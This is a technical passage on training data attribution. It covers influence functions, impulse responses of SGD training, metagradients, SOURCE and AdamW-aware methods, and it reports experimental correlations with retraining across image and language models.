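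Of the five premises, additivity and scaling held reasonably well for single deletions, while the premise about the counterfactual failed. All three held less well when Bae and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the training set, as the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation error by keeping the parameters close to their trained values, but it widened the proximity gap. Stronger weight decay reduced every part of the disagreement.

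### Why wide networks are nearly linear

Linearisation error fell as Bae and colleagues widened the perceptron's layers from 16 neurons to 8,192. The reason is that a wide network can change its output a great deal while each of its weights barely moves. Consider a network with $m$ neurons in one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\phi(w_r^\top x),$$

where each $a_r$ is 1 or −1 and $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. If the weights of every neuron move by about $\delta$ in a helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by about $\delta/\sqrt m$, and all of them together change it by $\sqrt m\,\delta$. To change the output by 1, each neuron therefore needs to move by only $1/\sqrt m$. The curvature of each neuron contributes about $\delta^2/\sqrt m$, which adds up to $\sqrt m\,\delta^2 = 1/\sqrt m$. Ignoring constants, the non-linear part of the change is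 10% with 100 neurons and 1% with 10,000. ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, and when the weights barely move, few neurons cross the kink.

In this limit the network is a weighted sum of fixed features, so training it with squared error is a least-squares problem. Zhang and Zhang (2021) used this in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* to derive a closed formula for the effect of deleting a training example, which is another form of the leverage correction. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell 7s from 9s and cars from planes, and penalized distance from the initial weights. For the 40 most influential training images, the rank correlation between the predictions and the results of retraining rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on the digits as the width grew from 10,000 to 80,000 neurons, and from 0.86 to 0.96 on the photographs.

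The ordinary influence formula can still fail in such a network. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a small term, its relative error is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how similar the training examples' features are. As the penalty goes to zero, the error goes to 100%. The two-parameter model above behaves this way. With a penalty of 0.01 on distance from the starting point, deleting the second example changes $b$ by −0.990, while the influence formula predicts −0.0098. The model is perfectly linear in its parameters, but its response to the weight of an example is not, because nothing else in the data holds $b$ in place. Width makes the network's outputs more linear in its parameters, but it doesn't remove the problem of changed stiffness.

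The theory of wide networks also covers few cases. Zhang and Zhang's theorem applies to two-layer networks in which only the first layer trains. The required width grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of examples, so 5,000 images would require more than $10^{29}$ neurons. Their experiments worked with far fewer, so the requirement is loose, but the theorem offers no guarantee for networks in use. The features of ordinary networks change substantially during training, so a linear approximation around the initial weights does not describe the whole run. An approximation around the trained weights may still work for small changes, which is all that the PBRF results required.

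This may also explain why Basu and colleagues saw accuracy fall with width. Fifty neurons are too few for the wide limit to apply, but when the dataset is small, extra parameters can add nearly flat directions and raise each example's leverage. Basu and colleagues' correlations measured the whole mismatch with retraining, whereas Bae and colleagues measured the linearisation error separately.

### Do better curvature estimates help?

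Hong and colleagues found that computing the formula more precisely brought its predictions closer to the results of retraining, which might not have happened if the formula estimates something else. They used small tanh networks and 1,617 images of handwritten digits, so that they could compute the full Hessian. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data, with 50 random seeds for each half, and calculated the LDS. The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix generally scored highest, followed by a version without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

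The most damaging approximation depended on the stage of training. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the total error in the curvature but 72% of the drop in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for 5% of the drop, and ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 47%. The smaller share for the Gauss–Newton matrix fits the formula for $R$, which shrinks as the network fits its training data. These networks were tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones, but they suggest that the Gauss–Newton matrix is a poor substitute for the Hessian in networks that stop training early.

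Wang and colleagues improved the inverse for larger networks with ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it with the geometric series. ASTRA also uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, so flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones and the series usually needed fewer than 200 steps instead of thousands. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores over several trained networks. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging, so the better inverse explains only part of the gain.

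When Wang and colleagues discarded the flat directions and kept only the steep ones, the LDS dropped substantially. Damping and truncated series suppress the flat directions most, so part of the poor record of influence functions comes from approximations that removed useful information.

A comparison on GPT-2 small supports the same point. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compress the stored gradients of training examples and compares it with other methods on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Multiplying compressed gradients without an inverse Hessian gave an LDS of 0.06. LoGRA, which uses gradients of the same size but includes an approximate inverse Hessian, reached 0.31, and LoRIF reached 0.34. EK-FAC, which does not compress the gradients, reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer a set of queries that LoRIF answered in under five minutes.

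### Leave-one-out in a language model

Computing the LDS involves deleting half the data at a time. To test single deletions, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models each missing a different one of the chosen sequences, for 2,550 runs in total. They then measured how each deletion changed the loss on 487 other passages, averaged over the seeds.

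All runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same batches for three passes through the data. Deleting a sequence reduced one batch in each pass from eight sequences to seven and left the others unchanged. The comparison therefore excludes the extra training that had obscured the effect of deletion in earlier tests.

For each passage, Li and colleagues ranked the 50 deletions by predicted and by actual effect. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). These intervals reflect only the choice of passages, so another 50 sequences could give somewhat different results.

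These correlations, in a model with 124 million parameters, are far higher than the near-zero values that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch, but they are still modest. A correlation of 0.4 means that the predicted ranks account for about 16% of the variation in the actual ones. Some of the remainder may be noise that 50 seeds did not average away, in which case even a perfect method would score below 1. The test also did not measure whether the predicted effects had the right size. Because Li and colleagues averaged both the effects and the scores over 50 runs, the result describes a sequence's average effect on GPT-2 small, which may differ from its effect on any one of the trained models.

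## An impulse followed through the steps of training

The influence formula uses only a network's final parameters, so it does not account for the order of the examples, the learning rate or the stopping time. An alternative is to leave an example out of one training step and follow the disturbance through every later step. The result is an impulse response in the usual engineering sense, with training steps in place of time. It exists even if the network never reaches a minimum, as long as each step is a smooth function of the parameters.

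### Inputs, activations and training data

A neural network can be disturbed through its input, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) or its training data. Recent work has produced Green's functions for inputs and activations, which are easy to mistake for evidence about training data.

Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, trained models on the equation of the continuous string. Each model received the load at points on a grid and learned to predict the sags. They extracted each model's Green's function by feeding the model a unit load at one point at a time. A linear model trained on cubic loads predicted other cubic loads almost perfectly, but its Green's function only loosely resembled the true one. A cubic has four coefficients, so the training data fixed the model's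 behaviour in only four of the grid's many directions. Training on random piecewise linear loads solved the problem. Inverting the learned matrix then gave a stiffness matrix like the beaded string's, in which each point interacts only with its neighbours.

Language models of the GPT-2 type keep a running vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to it. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) added a vector at one layer and token in these models, then measured how the disturbance spread to later layers and tokens. For small disturbances at one site, the errors in scaling and additivity mostly stayed below 20%, but they grew for larger disturbances.

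The weights stay fixed in both studies. The physics models' Green's functions relate a load to a predicted sag, and the language models' relate an earlier activation to a later one. Deleting a training example would change the weights, and so change these Green's functions. A model can also be linear in its input without being linear in its training data. The line fitted to three points is linear in $x$, but its slope is a non-linear function of each point's weight.

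### Skipping an example at one step

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At step $t$, the algorithm takes a small batch $S_t$ of examples and moves the parameters against the batch's average gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compare this run with a second one that has the same starting point and the same batches but skips example $z_j$.

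Let $\delta_t$ be the second run's parameters minus the first run's, and suppose that $z_j$ appears only at step $s$. The runs are identical up to that step. The second run then misses one gradient, which gives it a kick of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\nabla L(z_j,\theta_s).$$

From then on both runs use the same examples, but at slightly different parameters. Their gradients therefore differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and each step changes the gap to

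$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t.$$

If the final parameters are $\theta_T$, the remaining effect of the kick is

$$\delta_T \approx G(T,s)\,\delta_{s+1},\qquad G(T,s)=(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1}).$$

The matrix $G(T,s)$ is the Green's function of the linearised training process. Each column is the final response to a unit impulse in one parameter just after step $s$. The response depends on both $s$ and $T$, not just on the time between them, because the learning rate, the batch and the curvature all change during training. The leaking tank would behave the same way if its hole widened during the day. One recording would no longer be enough, because water poured in at noon would drain differently from water poured in at one o'clock.

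An example usually appears many times during training. Hara and colleagues add up the effects of its appearances:

$$\delta_T \approx \sum_s G(T,s)\,k_s,$$

where $k_s$ is the kick at step $s$, or zero if the batch doesn't contain the example. Engineers do the same to find how a structure moves under a varying load $p$. They split the load into brief impulses and add up what remains of each response at time $t$:

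$$u(t)=\int_0^t h(t-\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This is Duhamel's integral, in which $h$ is the structure's impulse response. The sum over training steps has the same form, with $G(T,s)$ in place of $h(t-\tau)$ and the kicks in place of the load.

If the loss is quadratic, the formula for a single skipped step is exact, however large the impulse. It stops being exact when the second run skips every appearance of the example, because the later batches then lose the example's curvature as well as its gradient. In the three-point regression, if gradient descent starts from zero and halves the remaining distance at each step, the predicted and actual effects of leaving out the third point are both −0.643 after one step. After two steps they are −0.700 and −0.907, and in the long run they are −0.230 and −0.643, the same gap as before. Following the path of training therefore doesn't correct for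 the change in curvature. The sum still gives only a derivative, though now of a particular training run.

### When the responses add up to the inverse Hessian

Take a single parameter with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies an earlier kick by $1-0.1\times2=0.8$. Suppose the parameter has settled at its minimum and an extra pull of strength 1 then acts at every step. The latest kick contributes 0.1, the one before it 0.08, the one before that 0.064, and so on. The total is

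$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.8}=0.5,$$

which is the inverse of the curvature. The response reaches 0.336 after five steps, 0.446 after ten and 0.494 after twenty. With a learning rate of 0.05 the kicks are half as large but fade more slowly, and the total is again $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$.

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, give the total for many parameters, which is the same geometric series that Koh and Liang used to avoid inverting the Hessian:

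$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^t = H^{-1}\big(I-(I-\eta H)^T\big)\;\longrightarrow\; H^{-1}.$$

The ordinary influence function is thus the settled response to a steady pull, like the sag of the string once it has stopped moving. For the limit to apply, the parameters must stay near one minimum until the effects of the early impulses have died out, and the curvature must be positive in every direction. The learning rate must also be less than 2 divided by the largest curvature, or the effect of an impulse grows from step to step. In a direction where the curvature is only 0.001, the effect takes about 6,900 steps to halve at a learning rate of 0.1.

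Hara and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang's calculation evaluates every Hessian at the final parameters, whereas the step-by-step response uses the Hessian at each step's parameters.

Ma and Nyarko turned the limit into an attribution method. They continue training from the final parameters twice, once with slightly more weight on one example and once with slightly less, and compare the two networks' outputs. On a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps. The LDS was 0.49, at least as high as for the other methods they compared. But this more faithful simulation of the response was still a poor predictor of the effect of removing one image and retraining, with a correlation of only about 0.02.

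The limit also has a version for non-convex losses. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the derivative through stochastic gradient descent approaches the influence function as training gets longer. This may help explain why influence functions sometimes work for networks that violate the conditions of the textbook derivation.

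### What negative curvature does to a kick

If the curvature is −2 instead, each step multiplies a kick by 1.2, so it grows to six times its original size after ten steps and 38 times after twenty. Under a steady pull of strength 1, the total response after ten steps is 2.6 and still growing, whereas the inverse curvature is −0.5. The inverse Hessian gives a finite answer with the wrong sign, as it did for the two-weight network that stopped training early. Ma and Nyarko add damping to keep their simulation stable.

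The growth usually stops when the parameters reach a region of positive curvature. For example, suppose gradient descent on the two-valley loss with $a=0$ starts at 0.01, just to the right of the hump, with a learning rate of 0.1. The product of the factors rises to about 40 after 45 steps, then falls towards zero as the run settles into the valley at 1. According to the derivative, then, a kick at the start has no lasting effect. This is true for a kick of −0.005, which leaves the parameter to the right of the hump. But a kick of −0.02 moves it to −0.01, to the left of the hump, and it ends at −1 instead of 1.

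Hara and colleagues' error bounds reflect this difference. If the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough, the bound shrinks over the steps after an example appears, because both the true and the estimated effects of the example fade. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the learning rate times the number of steps. These bounds describe the worst case, so actual errors can be much smaller.

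Hara and colleagues tested the method on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to rerun training without each example in turn. The tasks were to predict a label in the Adult dataset of tabular records, to sort newsgroup posts about two kinds of computer, and to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The models were logistic regressions and networks with two layers of eight neurons. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders.

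| Data | Logistic regression, step by step | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, step by step | Network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A tau of 0.45 means about 72% of pairs are in the right order. The step-by-step method did better throughout, but the network comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions. Hara and colleagues used damping of 1.0, which strongly suppresses the response in any direction with curvature well below 1. The reruns also kept the original starting point and batches, so they measured exactly the counterfactual that the step-by-step method estimates.

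In a larger test, they removed the images with the most harmful scores from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and retrained convolutional networks. Test errors fell significantly when they removed 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10. Following the response through only the last of the 20 passes worked about as well as following it through all of them. However, the main retraining runs left out the images only during the last pass, so these runs provide little evidence about the effects of earlier passes.

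### One backward pass for every example

Following an impulse forward through training takes a separate calculation for each training example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do this by updating the response alongside the parameters, which avoids storing the whole run and suits a small number of planned removals. Working backward takes much less computation when scoring every example's effect on one output.

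The backward calculation starts with the gradient of the output $f$ at the final parameters, $u_T=\nabla f(\theta_T)$, and applies the same factors in reverse:

$$u_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,u_{t+1}.$$

The vector $u_{s+1}$ measures how sensitive the final output is to a change in the parameters just after step $s$. The effect of skipping $z_j$ at that step is therefore

$$\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,u_{s+1}^\top\nabla L(z_j,\theta_s).$$

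Suppose the output is the parameter itself, the curvature is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and each of three steps uses one example. The sensitivities, from the last step back to the first, are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If the examples' gradients are 3, −2 and 1 in order of appearance, skipping each example on its own changes the final parameter by 0.192, −0.16 and 0.1 respectively. One backward pass gives all three effects, just as a single weight on the first bead did for the string.

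The result is a metagradient, the derivative of the final model's output taken through the whole training procedure. It can also be taken with respect to other choices, such as the learning rate at each step. When it is taken with respect to the weights on the training examples, as in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), it is the exact influence function of that run. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, so the calculation must also track disturbances to those averages.

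The difficulty is storage, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For GPT-2 small, one copy takes about half a gigabyte, so 10,000 steps would take about five terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reduces this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the state at a few points and repeats stretches of training to recover the states in between. This works only if training is fully repeatable. If the algorithm divides each stretch into $k$ parts, then for $T$ steps storage grows as $k\log_kT$ and the computation equals $1+\log_kT$ training runs. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$, that is roughly 40 saved states and five runs.

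Even an exact derivative can be useless if it is infinite. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often gave infinite metagradients. They connect this to outputs that change too abruptly with the training choices. Values this large can arise easily through repeated multiplication. An impulse that starts at size 1 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per step exceeds the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic after fewer than 500 steps. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the training procedures to respond more smoothly. The resulting metagradients were informative enough to design training data that cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

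### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and, within each, replaces the changing Hessians and gradients with their averages. The product of thousands of matrices then becomes a simple function of the curvature. For a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ has two relevant quantities:

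$$\text{share carried through the segment}=e^{-\eta K\sigma},\qquad \text{response built up within it}=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so that $\eta K=10$, the values are:

| Curvature | Inverse curvature | Response built up | Inverse with damping of 0.1 | Share carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 0.37 |
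| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 0.90 |
| 0 | infinite | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 13.0 | 20 | 1.65 |

In steep directions, the response has time to converge to the inverse curvature, but in flat directions the length of the segment limits it, much as damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, would. An influence function with this damping is roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment. The damping that practitioners add for numerical reasons can therefore approximate the effect of limited training, but only if its strength matches the run's $1/(\eta K)$. This also explains the truncated series' implicit damping of $1/(\alpha J)$, since the series approximates a short run of gradient descent.

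Segments matter most when training has several stages. Suppose a language model learns from general text and then from medical questions. To estimate the effect of a document in the first stage, SOURCE computes the response at the end of that stage and multiplies it by the fraction that remains after the second. If the second stage has the values in the table, almost none of the response remains in a direction with curvature 2, but 90% remains where the curvature is 0.01. An ordinary influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final model is optimal for both stages.

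The method needs only a few saved models (six in the paper's experiments). It predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods did in regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with a clear advantage for networks that had not converged or had been trained in stages. But its assumptions are strong. It treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, and it estimates an average over possible batch orders, so it can't distinguish between two appearances of an example in the same segment. The practical version also uses EK-FAC, which adds its own errors.

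### Influence that changes during training

A network can learn different things early and late in training, so the same example may help at one stage and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* using a Bayesian influence function. They sampled many parameter settings around a saved model and measured how the losses on two examples varied together, instead of inverting a Hessian.

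Their theory predicts what happens when a model switches between two configurations, $U$ and $V$. Let $\pi$ be the share of samples in $U$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average losses on the two examples. The covariance of the losses then contains the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)(a_U-a_V)(b_U-b_V).$$

The term is zero before and after the switch and largest halfway through. It is positive if both examples have a lower loss in the same configuration and negative if they have lower losses in different ones, so it can make influence peak temporarily or change sign. However, the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to stochastic gradient descent is still incomplete.

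Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network with the sparrow because both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example worsened its predictions for the sparrow. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar curve over time. They also left examples out for short periods, and the loss changed most when the omission coincided with the peak in measured influence.

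These two experiments vary different times in $G(T,s)$. One retrains without the dog example throughout and records the loss as training proceeds, which varies $T$, the time of measurement. The other leaves an example out for a short period, which varies $s$, the time of the kick. If the effect changes sign as $T$ varies, early and late appearances of the example don't necessarily have opposite effects on the final model, because later training can completely erase an early effect.

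Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from throughout training. They grouped tokens by their role in the text. Opening and closing brackets and similar delimiters helped the model predict each other very early in training, but this effect soon reversed. The influence among tokens in repeated sequences began to rise after about 128 steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then fell, which matches earlier findings on when these models learn to continue such repetitions. These influences were estimated without retraining the models. In a separate experiment on a small language model, giving repeated sequences more weight just as the ability to continue them began to form sped up its development far more than doing so earlier.

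Lee and colleagues warn that when a method sums an example's effects over the whole training run, effects from different stages might cancel. Suppose skipping an example's early appearances would raise the final test loss by 0.30 and skipping its late ones would lower it by 0.28. To first order, skipping them all would raise the loss by 0.02. That figure can accurately predict the effect of removing the example, even though the example had a large effect on the network at two stages.

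## How large a change and how long a run linear prediction can cover

Following a disturbance through every training step gives the exact derivative for that run. But removing data is a finite change, and the derivative predicts its effect only while the response is nearly linear. One direct check is to raise the weight of a training example by a small amount, then by twice that amount, and see whether the effect doubles.

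Let $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ be the change in the model's output when the weight rises by $\varepsilon$. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that simple prediction is possible only if $\Delta(2\varepsilon)$ is reasonably close to $2\Delta(\varepsilon)$. If the output is a smooth function $f$ of the weight, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta(2\varepsilon)-2\Delta(\varepsilon)=f''\varepsilon^2+\dots,$$

so the mismatch measures the curvature that the derivative leaves out. In the three-point regression, removing 20% of the third point's weight changes the slope 2.15 times as much as removing 10%, and removing all of it changes the slope 3.8 times as much as removing half.

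Training a neural network can fail the check in a worse way, because the output may jump up and down as the weight changes. For example, the function $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+0.01\sin(1000\varepsilon)$ has a slope of 11 at zero, so the linear prediction for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a change of 1.1. The actual change is 0.095. The derivative is correct, but it describes a ripple far narrower than the change in $\varepsilon$.

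### Making training smooth

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if a small change in the training choices, such as the weights on the examples, changes the metagradient only a little. To test this in practice, they train the model three times, with weights $w$, $w+hv$ and $w+2hv$, where $v$ is a direction of change and $h$ is a step size. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and the score is an average weighted toward parameters that moved further overall.

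Suppose the first step moves three parameters by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the second moves them by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The total movements have sizes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third parameter reverses direction, so the score is $0.5+0.3-0.2=0.6$.

The test is coarse because it uses only signs. In the two-valley loss, raising the extra weight from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4 moves the parameter left both times. The score is a perfect 1, even though the second move is about 17 times as long as the first.

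Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and some of the roughness comes from the network's design. Engstrom and colleagues found that training an image classifier is smoother when batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, is applied before the activation function instead of after it. Scaling down the network's final outputs also helps, and the width and batch size matter. The smoother recipes produced only slightly less accurate networks. Ilyas and Engstrom's image network also uses a smooth approximation to max pooling. Ordinary max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change can switch which value it passes on.

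Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is a running average of its squared gradients. This causes a separate problem because the derivative of $\sqrt v$, $1/(2\sqrt v)$, grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. At $v=10^{-12}$ it is 500,000. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the root caps it at 500. Ilyas and Engstrom added $10^{-6}$ for one language model and $10^{-8}$ for another.

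They also found a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then cover only the data used after that point. If the recipe is rough, some such change is necessary, because no method with additive scores can predict the effects of removals well, however accurately it computes the derivative.

### Removing 1% of the data from a fixed run

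*MAGIC* avoids all the sources of disagreement with retraining that Bae and colleagues separated, except linearisation, the fifth. Ilyas and Engstrom retrain from the original starting parameters with the original order of examples, which is the counterfactual that the metagradient describes. They need no damping penalty, converged model or approximate inverse. Apart from numerical noise, any remaining disagreement is linearisation error, so the experiment tests almost nothing but whether effects scale and add linearly.

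They ran it in three settings. In the first, they trained ResNet-9 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 12 passes in batches of 1,000, or 600 steps. In the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained language model GPT-2 on 4,608 Wikipedia passages. In the third, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion parameters, on some 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. For Gemma-2B, they trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) and measured the loss on multiple-choice exam questions.

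Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and found that the metagradient's predictions had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. On the same tests, the best earlier methods reached about 0.25 for ResNet-9 and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. The metagradient also predicted the actual size of the loss, but Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the other methods' predictions to plot them on the same axes.

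These results strongly support superposition. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 takes 500 images out of every pass of a non-convex training run, yet adding up 500 separate derivatives ranked the outcomes almost perfectly.

The LDS fell as the removed share grew towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to curvature in the response to the weights, and describe their method as in some sense optimal among linear predictors. That description holds for small removals, but a line fitted to the results of large removals could predict them better than the exact derivative at the full dataset. In the three-point regression, for example, the derivative is 0.230, while the slope that correctly predicts the effect of removing half the third point's weight is 0.338.

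*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures. Chen and colleagues wanted to score many outputs with less computation, since the exact calculation needs a separate backward pass through training for each one. As a reference, they computed the exact derivatives for hundreds of outputs and compared them with 300 retrained models at each removal fraction.

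| Model | Training | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | from scratch, 2,000 steps | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model, children's stories | fine-tuning, 256 steps | 0.995 | 0.996 |

There is no single removal fraction at which linear prediction fails. The fine-tuned language model responded almost linearly to the loss of 5% of its data, while the image network, ResNet-9, already showed a clear decline at that fraction. The ResNet-9 figures are averages over ten runs with different random seeds, and the language-model figures are averages over four.

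Curvature may not explain all of the image network's error. If the error came only from interactions between pairs of removed images, the ratio of its variance to that of the predicted effects would grow in proportion to the number of images removed, or fivefold from 1% to 5%. If we treat the LDS as an ordinary correlation $\rho$, this ratio is $1/\rho^2-1$, which grows only about threefold, from 0.21 to 0.65. Part of the error at 1% therefore probably has a source that does not grow with the number of images removed, such as small-scale roughness like the ripple in the sine example.

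### The optimiser, the learning rate and the steps that remain

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied a much smaller change. They skipped one example at one training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the change in loss with the step-by-step prediction. They divide the errors of such predictions into three classes:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one.
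- Algorithm errors come from approximations in the calculation, above all the linear one.
- System errors come from rounding and from small variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation.

System errors were small. The main configuration error was that existing formulas assumed the optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even for networks trained with AdamW.

The difference matters from the first step. Under SGD, skipping an example that supplies a fifth of the batch's gradient shortens the step by a fifth. AdamW moves each parameter by

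$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradients, $\hat v$ a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. At the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g^2$, so the parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign, whatever the gradient's size. Skipping the example changes nothing at that step unless it flips the sign. It does change both averages, however, and they affect the steps that follow.

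Deng and colleagues therefore apply the disturbance to the gradient and track how it changes each parameter and each of the two averages. The Green's function of training acts on a vector three times as long, which takes about three times the memory and computation. They tested this method on a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, on GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, and on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions. The figures are rank correlations with the replayed runs.

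| Network | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Perceptron | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Perceptron | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional network | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
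| GPT-2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula did better in every row. The advantage comes from matching the optimiser, since the order reversed when Deng and colleagues trained both digit networks with SGD. For the perceptron trained with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047.

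In all four settings, accuracy rose as the learning rate fell. This is only limited support for linear prediction, because a network barely changes at a very low learning rate, and its response is then naturally close to linear. Apart from weight decay, AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate at each step. The perceptron trained for 78 steps, so at a rate of $10^{-5}$ no parameter could move by more than about 0.0008.

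Deng and colleagues also found that the predictions became less accurate as more steps remained after the skipped example. Near the end of training, the predictions ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. In the GPT-2 runs, lengthening training reduced accuracy more at the higher learning rate. Doubling the number of training passages from 512 to 1,024 doubled the run from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ the correlation fell from 0.810 to 0.785, but at $10^{-4}$ it fell from 0.672 to 0.327.

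The reason is that each step's linearisation error is itself a small impulse, which later steps carry forward. Let $e_t$ be the true disturbance at step $t$ minus the predicted one. Deng and colleagues derive

$$e_{t+1}\approx(I-A_t)\,e_t-r_t,$$

where $A_t$ plays the part of $\eta_tH_t$ under AdamW and $r_t$ is the new error at that step. To leading order, $r_t$ is proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the disturbance. A disturbance twice as large therefore adds four times as much error per step, and a longer run gives these errors more time to build up.

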